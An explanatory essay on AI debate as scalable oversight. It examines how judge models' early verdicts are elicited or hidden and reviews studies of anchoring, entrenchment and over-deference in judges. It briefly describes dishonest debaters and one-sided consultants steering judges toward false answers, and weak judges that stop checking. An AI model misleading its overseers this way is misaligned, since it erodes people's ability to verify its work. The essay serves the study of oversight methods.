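# Eliciting or withholding a judge model's early verdict in AI debate

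## What a judge believes before the debate, and four ways to handle it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, uses their arguments to decide which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe it as a training game in *AI safety via debate*. Both agents see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on the empirical claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim holds, a judge can reach answers it could not have worked out alone.

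Most judges lean towards one answer before the first argument, because language models have often seen the relevant facts in training and people have hunches. Some experimenters never ask about that leaning. Others record it, and some of them let the judge see what it said. A judge that has already stated an answer may read the debate differently from one that has not, in which case the final accuracy partly reflects the effect of asking.

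### The judge's task, with an example

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 questions about science and technology. One of them, used here as a running example, concerns US policy on commercial supersonic aviation in the 1970s. Statement 1 is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. Statement 2 is that the government funded exploratory research into supersonic flight and moved on after concluding that it was not viable. Statement 1 is correct. A judge who believes that nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably prefer Statement 2. Carro and colleagues designed the pair to work that way, and every false statement in their set fits a broader false belief about its topic.

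Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, then argued the question over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. In the first round, the debater for Statement 1 cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and a 1973 federal ban on civil supersonic flight over US territory. The debater for Statement 2 said the research had never produced a reliable commercial aircraft and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That argument is plausible to a reader who has never heard of Concorde. After the last round, the judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100.

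Experimenters can measure what the opponent contributes to a debate by removing it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge can question the expert but hears no opposing argument. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. A consultant defending Statement 2 could talk about research budgets for three rounds and never mention Concorde.

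The other standard baseline, direct question answering, uses no experts. In the version that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the judge model receives the question and the two answers and chooses one. A protocol that beats consultancy but not direct question answering has protected the judge from a lone persuader without adding to its knowledge. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is likely a weak baseline, because half of the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

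### Four designs

A judge's prior verdict is the answer it gives, or would give if asked, before reading any argument. The judge has this leaning whether or not anyone asks.

The simplest approach is not to ask the judge for an early verdict. A blind judge reads the finished debate and answers once, as the model judges did in the study by Kenton and colleagues. Their direct question answering runs measure how often the same model is right without help, so a reader can compare its accuracy with and without the debate, but cannot see whether its answer to a given question changed.

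With a hidden prior verdict, the experimenter asks the judge model the question in a separate call, stores the answer, and then starts a new call that contains the debate but no mention of the earlier answer. The judge's input when it decides can therefore be identical to a blind judge's. Only the experimenter benefits, by learning which answer the judge favored on each question before the debate and whether its answer changed afterward. Direct question answering becomes a hidden prior verdict when someone pairs each answer with the judge's answer to the same question after the debate.

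This works for a model because its reply depends on its fixed weights and on the text in its context, and the experimenter controls the text. People remember their first answer even after a survey removes it from the screen, so measuring their leaning may change it. The nearest substitute with people is to question one group before the debate and a different group after it, which yields two averages but doesn't show who changed their mind. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, built an experiment on this difference, calling the measurement "something impossible in human participants". They recorded the probability a model gave to each of two options when it answered, then asked again, showing the first answer in some conditions and replacing it with "xx" in others. Their masking is slightly less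 clean than a fresh call, since the second prompt still mentions that the model had an original answer, though not which one.

A committed judge states a prior verdict and still has it in context when it decides. An experimenter can leave the prior verdict out of a model's final prompt but can't erase it from a person's memory. The people in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition chose a statement, read the debate and chose again, so they were all committed judges. They also gained more from debate than most of the model judges did.

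The last design asks the judge for a verdict repeatedly. Michael and colleagues had their human judges give a probability for each answer at the start of each debate and revise it after every round. This records changes that asking only before and after the debate would miss. In a small example from Irving and colleagues, two agents argue over a holiday destination. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because of the weather. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look right, until Bob mentions an expedited service that takes two weeks. A judge reporting after every statement would reasonably switch from Bali to Alaska and back, but the first and last answers alone would show no change. Because of such reversals, Irving and colleagues do not end the debate when the judge first feels able to decide.

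How much any of this matters depends on how strongly the judge leans before the debate. Michael and colleagues took their questions from science fiction stories that the judges could not read. In 91% of debates the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so there was hardly an early verdict to become attached to. They list strong preexisting views among the things they did not test. Their results favour debate, but they are poor evidence about a judge who starts out convinced of something false.

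### Who else sees the verdict, and another meaning of "blind"

Experimenters can hide a judge's early verdict from the debaters as well as from the judge's own later context. Carro and colleagues hid it from the debaters, while the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment saw the judge's probabilities after each round and could aim their next speech at whatever doubt remained. An honest debater can use that knowledge to clear up a misunderstanding, but a dishonest one can use it to reinforce a false intuition. Experimenters who use several judges must also decide whether the judges see one another's answers. Carro and colleagues tried both. In voting, each judge decided without seeing the other votes, while in deliberation the judges read one another's arguments before deciding again.

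Other papers use "blind" in a sense unrelated to prior verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) calls a judge blind if it sees a system's output without the material the output was supposed to respect, such as the source article, and informed if it sees both. The judges of Michael and colleagues were blind in this sense because they never saw the story, yet they stated their leaning before every debate and after every round. A judge that is blind to its prior verdict may also have read the whole source.

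### What a proper change of mind looks like

Whether a judge clings to its first answer or gives it up too easily depends on how far it ought to have moved. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

odds after the argument = odds before the argument × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a given argument if the first answer is correct, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is. An argument with a ratio of 3 favours the first answer, one with a ratio of 1/3 favours the second by the same amount, and one with a ratio of 1 should leave the odds unchanged.

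If a judge gives Statement 1 a probability of 0.7, the odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 7/3. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 7, a probability of 0.875, and a counter-argument with a ratio of 1/3 brings them back to 7/3. If the counter-argument comes first, the odds drop to 7/9, and the argument then raises them back to 7/3.

| Order of the arguments | Before the debate | After the first argument | After the second |
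|---|---|---|---|
| For Statement 1, then against | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| Against Statement 1, then for | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Both judges should end at the probability they started with, although the one in the second row should favour the wrong answer halfway through. If each argument has the same likelihood ratio wherever it appears, a judge whose final probability depends on the order of the arguments has departed from the rule. Psychologists have described how people do this, for instance in Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. In a real transcript, a rebuttal that comes before the speech it answers may be hard to follow and therefore deserve less weight, so not every order effect is a mistake.

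Because Kumaran and colleagues invented the evidence, they could apply the standard exactly. Their model received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. If the first model is 70% sure of option b, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time recommends a, the odds on b go from 7/3 to 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, and the model should end at 50%. A debate speech has no stated accuracy, and the side a debater supports isn't evidence, since the experimenter assigned it. Only the quality of the case can be informative, and nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a given argument. Experiments on debate therefore have to look for departures from the standard indirectly, by changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of the speeches or whether an old answer is visible.

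Anchoring occurs when an earlier answer or number influences a later judgment more than its evidential value justifies. Counting the same knowledge twice can cause it. Suppose the judge is again at 0.7 and sees its own earlier choice of Statement 1 in the transcript. If it treats that choice as evidence from a separate source that is right 70% of the time, its odds rise from 7/3 to 7/3 × 7/3, a probability of about 0.84, even though no debater has spoken and it has learned nothing new.

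Entrenchment is keeping a prior verdict against arguments that should have changed it. If the judge starts at 0.7 for Statement 1 and meets an argument with a ratio of 1/3, it should fall to 0.44 and switch. If it falls only to 0.6 and stays with Statement 1, it is entrenched. Capitulation is the reverse error, dropping a prior verdict for arguments that should not have been enough. With a ratio of 1/2, the judge should fall only to 0.54 and stay with Statement 1, so a judge that switches has capitulated. The same model can make both errors. Kumaran and colleagues report that the models they tested held on to answers they could see and also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

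### Why net accuracy misleads

Suppose a judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 before the debates and on 80 afterwards. It may have ignored every argument, or it may have changed 15 wrong answers to right ones and 15 right answers to wrong ones. The first kind of change is a correction and the second a corruption, and net accuracy measures only the difference between them. A starting score of 80 is realistic. Carro and colleagues' model judges, when their instructions planted no belief, were right on 79.58% of the questions before reading any of the debate.

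The problem appears in their human consultancy condition, where accuracy fell only from 51.25% to 48.75% even though 34 of the 80 participants changed their answer after listening to a single advocate. Of these, 16 moved from the wrong statement to the right one and 18 moved the other way. McNemar's test, which is used for paired answers like these, compares the two kinds of switch and so finds no effect. That result is fair for accuracy, but it is a poor measure of how persuadable the participants were.

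Counts of corrections and corruptions are also hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts were wrong or right before the debate. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed two of the three to hold a false general belief about the topic, and took a majority vote before and after the debate. Accuracy was 12.12% both times, and 10.61% of the 198 panel decisions switched in each direction, which is 21 corrections and 21 corruptions. But only 24 decisions had been right before the debate. Debate overturned 21 of those 24 and corrected 21 of the 174 that had been wrong. The pattern is reversed for the imaginary judge with 80 right answers, since 15 corrections would fix three quarters of its errors, while 15 corruptions would spoil fewer than one in five of its correct answers.

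Some switches are not caused by any argument. A model that samples its words with some randomness can answer the same question differently each time, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change its answer. Kumaran and colleagues included a control in which the model saw neither its first answer nor any advice, and used the rate of switching there as the baseline for the other conditions. Carro and colleagues set the randomness of their proprietary models to zero, which addresses variation from sampling but not from wording.

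We can also infer less about a judge's reasoning from corrections and corruptions than the names suggest. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 0.55 and then heard a strong but misleading case may have followed Bayes' rule exactly in switching, but the switch still counts as a corruption. A judge who stays wrong may have heard no good reason to switch. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates their judges got wrong, the debater on the correct side had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Some of those judges may have been stubborn, but comparing answers before and after the debate cannot distinguish them from judges whose honest debater argued poorly.

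## Judges who decide without first giving an answer

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues never asked a judge for its opinion before it had read the debate. They used 128 questions from each of nine question sets. The models are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but later experimenters still compare debate with consultancy and direct question answering in much the same way.

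They reduced every question to two answers, one right and one wrong. In three of the nine question sets, the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not. QuALITY has questions about science fiction stories, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. The third, GPQA, has very hard science questions, and the text was an expert's explanation of the answer. In five sets, everyone had the same information: exam questions, school arithmetic, synthetic logic puzzles, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GPQA without the explanation. The ninth, MMMU, combined college-level questions with images.

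Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, the only judge that could read images.

The direct question answering runs can stand in for a prior verdict, since each model answered the same questions in separate calls with and without the debate. They are an imperfect substitute because the prompts also differed. The direct prompt addressed the model as an expert looking for the correct answer, while the debate prompt addressed it as an expert judge weighing the evidence presented. Some of the difference between the two answers may therefore come from the prompts rather than the arguments.

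Where the judge lacked the source text, debate beat direct question answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. Handing the judge the article worked better still, for all four models. Where nobody had extra information, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it.
- GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
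- Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse with debate.

On the image questions, Gemini Pro 1.5 showed no significant difference either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 slightly or not at all.

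A null result like the one for Gemini Pro 1.0 could still include corrections and corruptions that cancel out. The same judge answered the same questions under both protocols, so the researchers could have counted these changes, but they did not. They used the pairing in their significance test, which shuffles the labels "debate" and "direct" within each question and checks how often chance produces a difference in averages as large as the real one.

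Two side findings from Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's own view can matter even when nobody asks for it. Telling the judge to reason before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. They suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better reasoning from the debaters. They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. The judge may have been entrenched in its own view or unable to follow the rebuttal, and the transcripts would look the same either way. The model's answers to the same puzzles without a debate would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

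### Starting near chance

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a much larger gain using only QuALITY. Their judges couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked which quotations matched the text. Without any help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Debate raised these to 76% and 88%, and consultancy to 54% and 78%. A model judge that had the whole story scored 92.5%.

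A rise from 48 right answers in a hundred to 76 could mean that debate corrected 28 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or at most that it corrected all 52 wrong answers and spoiled 24 right ones. The difference matters less than usual for the model judges, because most of their unaided answers were probably close to guesses, and a judge has little reason to stick with a guess. The result is good evidence that debaters can pass on information, but it doesn't test whether they can change a belief the judge already holds.

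### A critic who is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) kept the judge blind but had it decide whether a model's solution to a problem is correct. That model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and declares whether it agrees before the judge decides. Neither model has to defend an assigned position, and if the critic agrees there may be no dispute.

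They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests settle whether a program is correct, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few examples and must reproduce a colored grid exactly. Each judge faced the same decision in four formats:

- the solution alone, which they call opening-only consultancy
- the solution and the proposer's defence of it, which is consultancy
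- the solution and the critic's first statement, or opening-only debate
- the full debate, with two rounds of speeches from both sides

The first format is a closer stand-in for a prior verdict than direct question answering. The judge answers the same yes-or-no question with and without the arguments, so the two verdicts are directly comparable. In direct question answering, the judge solves a programming problem, which is a different task from deciding whether a given program works.

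The measure is macro-F1, which penalizes a judge for accepting or rejecting everything. It begins with two quantities. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same calculation for rejected solutions gives a second F1 score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44, because its F1 is 0.89 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, none of which it rejected.

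Debate beat consultancy in three of the five debater-judge pairings. In the table, "solves alone" is the share of problems each model solves without help, with the debater's share listed first.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Solves alone | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points |
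| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points |

Debate may still have had an effect in the last two results, since the experiment could not reliably detect gains smaller than about three to five points. The first result depends on the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues later removed four instructions from the prompt, including one to distrust the proposer's defence and one to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The gain for Qwen3.5-35B then fell to 7.3 points, which is why they give the overall range as 7 to 16. The score for debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.847, but the score for consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774. About half of the original advantage therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at assessing a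 one-sided case.

Replacing the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, with the same transcripts and original instructions, also shrank debate's gain over consultancy, to 3.3 points. Again, consultancy improved while debate stayed the same. Debate's apparent benefit depends heavily on how badly the judge does without a critic.

### Default verdicts and what moves them

When they saw only the solution, the judges had different tendencies. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which each judge accepted a wrong solution, followed by the percentage on which it rejected a right one.

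| Judge | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

The first number minus the second is how many more solutions the judge accepted than were correct. When shown only the solution, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 12 too many per hundred, while Opus 4.5 accepted 5 too few. Gemini 3 Flash accepted slightly too many and Qwen3-4B slightly too few. The changes to the Qwen prompt suggest that these tendencies depend on both the model and its instructions.

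Reading a one-sided defence from the proposer made Opus 4.5 much more likely to accept. It accepted 25 too many per hundred, but its total error rate fell from 37.0% to 30.3%. In Elasky and colleagues' question-by-question comparison, the defence changed Opus 4.5's verdict on 42 of 119 puzzles, 39 times from rejecting to accepting. Since each verdict is either right or wrong, the fall in errors implies that 25 of these changes corrected a mistake and 17 introduced one. The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognize correct rules, but it also made wrong rules look convincing. On code, the same kind of defence changed 115 of Qwen3.5-35B's 988 verdicts, 58 towards accepting and 57 towards rejecting, so its overall tendency to accept or reject barely changed.

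The critic's effect also depended on how the judge decided by default. Adding the critic's first statement to the bare solution made Qwen3.5-35B 35 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong program and hardly changed how it treated right ones. Opus 4.5 instead became 33 points more likely to accept a right solution and 8.5 points more likely to accept a wrong one. These large shifts from the judges' defaults are evidence against strong entrenchment in a blind judge, but they don't show how either model would have behaved with its earlier verdict in view.

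The rest of the debate rarely changed the verdict. Full and opening-only debates produced the same verdict on 99.2% of questions for Gemini 3 Flash, 94.1% for Opus 4.5 and 96.3% for Qwen3.5-35B. The judge in a full debate read the whole transcript before giving its only verdict, so the agreement is probably not due to judges sticking to an early answer. More likely, the later speeches contained little that was new, or the first critique had the most influence on the verdict.

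These agreement rates also give a rough check on random variation. Gemini 3 Flash's two verdicts came from separate calls and matched on 119 of 120 puzzles, which would be very unlikely if it often changed its answer by chance. Chance may matter more when there is no critic and the judge is less certain.

Qwen3-4B behaved differently. The later speeches changed its verdict on 132 of 988 problems, 104 of them from reject to accept. These changes corrected 67 wrong verdicts but made 65 correct ones wrong, so its error rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points. An experimenter looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the judge ignored the rebuttals.

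### Judges that stop checking

To find out why two of the judges gained nothing from debate, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' written reasoning. Opus recorded whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing a program, deriving a puzzle's rule or constructing a counterexample. The three judges that benefited from debate had done such work in at least 78% of their correct verdicts in every format.

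The other two judges checked less when a critic took part. The checking rate for gpt-oss-20B was 67% with the solution alone, 82% with the proposer's defence added, 16% with the critic's first statement and 31% in the full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the rates in the same four conditions were 61%, 67%, 25% and 53%. The researchers think these two judges treated the critic's statement as testimony to summarize, while the rest treated it as a claim to test.

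In one example, a problem asks for a tree with n nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. The proposer's program allowed sums as small as n, although the true minimum is 2n − 1. Without the critic's input, Qwen3.5-35B traced the program through the sample inputs and approved it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, built an input on which the program fails, and rejected the program.

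The other program gives the wrong output when its input is zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of test inputs in which the program had a special rule for zero, which it does not have. The judge then dismissed the critic's objection and accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

The results leave some doubt about the explanation. On both pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so even a judge that checked everything would have gained little from it. Elasky and colleagues say that a better critic and a judge that checks both matter, but both were missing in the same pairings, so five pairings are not enough to separate their effects. Simple deference also doesn't explain all the results. In the full debates, the gpt-oss critic endorsed a wrong solution on 17.3% of problems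 and the judge on only 13.5%, so the judge was not just copying the critic.

The measurements of checking are also rough. A single model did all the reviewing, no person checked its labels, and each rate is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so its margin of error is 10 to 13 percentage points. The drops for gpt-oss-20B are well outside that margin, but some of those for Qwen3-4B are not.

### The leaning that remains

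In the blind design, the judge has no earlier answer in its context, so it cannot favor one for the sake of consistency or count its own first choice as a second opinion. If it still gives a good argument too little weight, the cause is something other than consistency with an earlier answer.

The judge's initial leaning stays in the model's weights and can still affect how it reads the arguments. Some of this influence is proper under Bayes' rule. But an experimenter who sees only the final answer cannot tell how much the leaning affected it, or whether the judge relied on the leaning too much.

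Elasky and colleagues paired the verdicts, which recovers part of this information with little extra effort. But their question-by-question counts mostly show whether verdicts changed to accepting or rejecting, so readers have to work out the corrections and corruptions from the error rates.

### Choosing questions the judge once got wrong

Testing debate only on the questions a judge first got wrong makes debate look better than it is, because a judge whose answers vary will get some of those questions right on a second attempt without any help. An experimenter who has recorded prior verdicts might still select questions this way because it saves money and seems to measure directly how many wrong answers a debate can fix.

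Suppose a judge answers 100 questions twice, with no debate either time. Its chance of being right is 90% on each of 50 questions, 50% on each of another 30 and 10% on each of the remaining 20. Its two attempts at a question are independent.

| Questions | Chance of being right | Expected wrong at first | Of those, right the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
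| 20 | 0.1 | 18 | 1.8 |
| **100** | | **38** | **13.8** |

The judge gets 62 of 100 questions right on average in both attempts, so it has not improved. But if the experimenter keeps only the 38 questions it first got wrong, 13.8 of them, or 36%, appear to have been corrected. Across the full set, an equal number of right answers turn wrong and cancel the gain, but the experimenter has excluded those questions. This effect, called regression to the mean, would inflate the apparent benefit of any treatment tried on the 38 questions.

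Turning off random sampling only partly helps, because the wording of the prompt still changes. A better remedy is to ask the selected questions again without a debate, measure how often the judge corrects its answers, and count only the corrections after debate that exceed that rate. Keeping all the questions avoids the problem altogether.

Elasky and colleagues revised their judge's instructions after noticing cases in which the judge accepted a program after the critic's first statement but rejected it after the full debate, even though the proposer and the critic agreed that it was correct. The judge often cited a bug that did not exist. In one case, the supposed bug was a line of code that would overwrite the wrong list entry, but the line just above prevented this. The team suspected that the instruction to find an independent counterexample was the cause, so they removed it along with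 the others and judged the full set of problems again. The macro-F1 score for debate rose by 0.014, which is within sampling noise. If they had rejudged only the cases they had noticed, some verdicts would have changed back by chance, and the new prompt would have appeared to fix the problem.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects questions using the answers of two consultants rather than the judge's. It keeps only questions on which the consultants disagree and one of them is right. Judges scored 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with a protocol that lets the consultants change their minds. Because the filter keeps only disputed questions, the 49.2% is not comparable with accuracy on a full question set. The filter does not by itself produce the false corrections described above.

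The selection effect also works in reverse. If the experimenter with the imaginary judge had kept only the 62 questions it first got right, the judge would have answered 13.8 of them wrong on the second attempt. A debate that had no effect would then appear to have changed 22% of the judge's correct answers to wrong ones.

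## The same model with its first answer shown or hidden

The advice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues isolates the difference between a committed judge and one whose earlier verdict is hidden, because the same model answers the same questions under both conditions. It also shows how often a model changes its verdict without being given a reason.

The main task was to pick a city's latitude from two options, the true figure and one 50% above or below it. For Ban Pa Sak, the options were 16.8 and 25.3. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, chose correctly about three times in four.

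A second prompt then repeated the question and the model's first answer, either shown or masked, and added the fictitious adviser's recommendation and accuracy. The accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The advice agreed with the model's first answer, opposed it, or was neutral, with "xx" in place of the recommendation. Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each of the 36 combinations of answer display, advice type and accuracy.

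The adviser's stated accuracy was also fictional. Whenever the adviser opposed a model that was right 75% of the time, the adviser was wrong 75% of the time, even if the prompt gave its accuracy as 90%. We would therefore learn little about the model's judgment by sorting its changes of mind into corrections and corruptions.

### Measuring confidence without asking for it

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Kumaran and colleagues took the logits for "a" and "b" at the point just after "My answer is:" and converted them into probabilities:

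confidence in a = e^(x_a/τ) / (e^(x_a/τ) + e^(x_b/τ))

Here x_a and x_b are the two logits, and τ is a constant that makes the probabilities less extreme when it is above 1. The researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that brought confidence closest to the actual share of right answers on 40,000 other latitude questions. If the logit for "a" is 4.6 higher than the logit for "b", the unadjusted probability of "a" is 0.99 and the adjusted confidence is 0.80.

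This number never appears in the conversation, so the model cannot read it later. After the advice, the researchers again measured confidence in the option the model had chosen first, even if it switched to the other one.

The confidence a judge states in words is a different measurement from token-based confidence. The lead researcher, Kumaran, later compared the two in four models that answered without extended reasoning (*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, 2026). Token-based confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. For confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 100, the range was 51% to 68%, where chance is 50%. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. The judges in Carro and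 colleagues' debates stated their confidence, so an 80 from one of them may not mean the same as a 0.80 from Gemma.

### What a visible answer does

Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. Under opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed its answer when the advice was neutral and the answer was shown.

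In the baseline condition, where the first answer was hidden and the advice was neutral, the averages imply that Gemma still changed up to 12.5% of its answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o changed 35.2% in the same condition, on a harder version of the task in which the wrong latitude was only 6.25% away from the right one. Showing GPT-4o its first answer reduced that share to 0.7%.

Without that baseline, an experimenter could easily have credited a third of GPT-4o's verdicts to a debate that had no effect. The figure would differ for other questions because it depends on how unsure the model is. Gemma's baseline rate fell steadily as its initial confidence rose.

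Kumaran and colleagues call the model's tendency to favor its visible first answer a choice-supportive bias, psychology's term for people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, after controlling for the type and accuracy of the advice.

The researchers also calculated the confidence that Bayes' rule would prescribe, given the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. Their over- or underconfidence score is the average of observed minus prescribed confidence, so a positive score means that the model ended up too sure of its first answer.

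| Advice to Gemma 3 12B | First answer shown | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.210 | +0.001 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +0.090 | +0.051 |
| Opposes the first answer | +0.086 | −0.300 |

With neutral advice, the model was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden. Showing the answer made it 0.21 too confident, although this added no new information. With opposing advice and the answer hidden, its confidence fell 0.30 too far.

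The score for opposing advice with the answer shown is misleadingly small. Gemma reacted far too strongly to the advice, but the visible answer pushed its confidence back up by a similar amount. For the larger Gemma 3 27B, the two errors happened to cancel almost completely, leaving a score of +0.007.

### Copying, context and ownership

The researchers also tested whether the model was only copying the letter it saw. They switched to a task it always got right, choosing the even number from a pair, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was still reading the question. Why it kept the false answer in the remaining quarter of trials is less clear, because some of the advice favored the wrong number and the 74.5% is an average over all the advice. The task was also very easy, and a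 judge that finds a question difficult has less reason to reject a false answer.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the bias arises because text in the prompt outweighs facts the model has to recall from training. They invented 400 cities and put all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma still changed its first answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). This setup is closer to that of a debate judge, which also has the relevant material in its context.

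Crediting the visible answer to a different model of similar size removed the bias. Gemma then departed from that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which was not a significant difference.

This is the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies, since only the other model's answer is independent evidence. Double counting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a model that mistook its own answer for independent evidence should be moved at least as much by an answer it believes to be independent. However, the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have led Gemma to discount that model's answer.

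### The other models

Three other models also kept their first answers more often when they could see them. The table gives the percentage of answers each model changed when given opposing advice. The last column gives the gap between the hidden and shown conditions in percentage points, averaged over all kinds of advice.

| Model | Shown, opposing advice | Hidden, opposing advice | Gap over all advice |
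|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2 | 85.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2 | 73.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 87.9 | 15.3 |
| o1-preview | 36.2 | 81.8 | 24.5 |

OpenAI's o1-preview reasons at length before it answers, but this reasoning did not remove the bias. The researchers could afford to test it on only 150 questions per condition and could not read its token probabilities.

GPT-4o is a partial exception. It almost never changed a visible answer when given neutral advice, but when given opposing advice it changed its answer nearly as often with the answer shown as with it hidden. It was badly underconfident in both cases, scoring −0.250 with the answer shown and −0.312 with it hidden.

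A small DeepSeek chat model did not fit the pattern. It changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%). The researchers concluded that the model could not follow the advice and did not analyze it further.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

To measure how strongly the models reacted to advice, Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed change in confidence by the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. A ratio of 1 would match Bayes' rule. For opposing advice with the answer hidden, the ratio averaged 2.58 for Gemma 3 12B, 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. The ratios for agreeing advice were close to 1, at 1.10, 1.26 and 1.08 respectively.

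Suppose a model is 0.8 confident in option b and an adviser that is right 70% of the time recommends option a. The odds on b should fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7, or about 1.71, so the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 0.63. That is a drop of about 0.17. If the drop were 2.6 times as large, its confidence in b would fall to about 0.36 and the model would switch to a.

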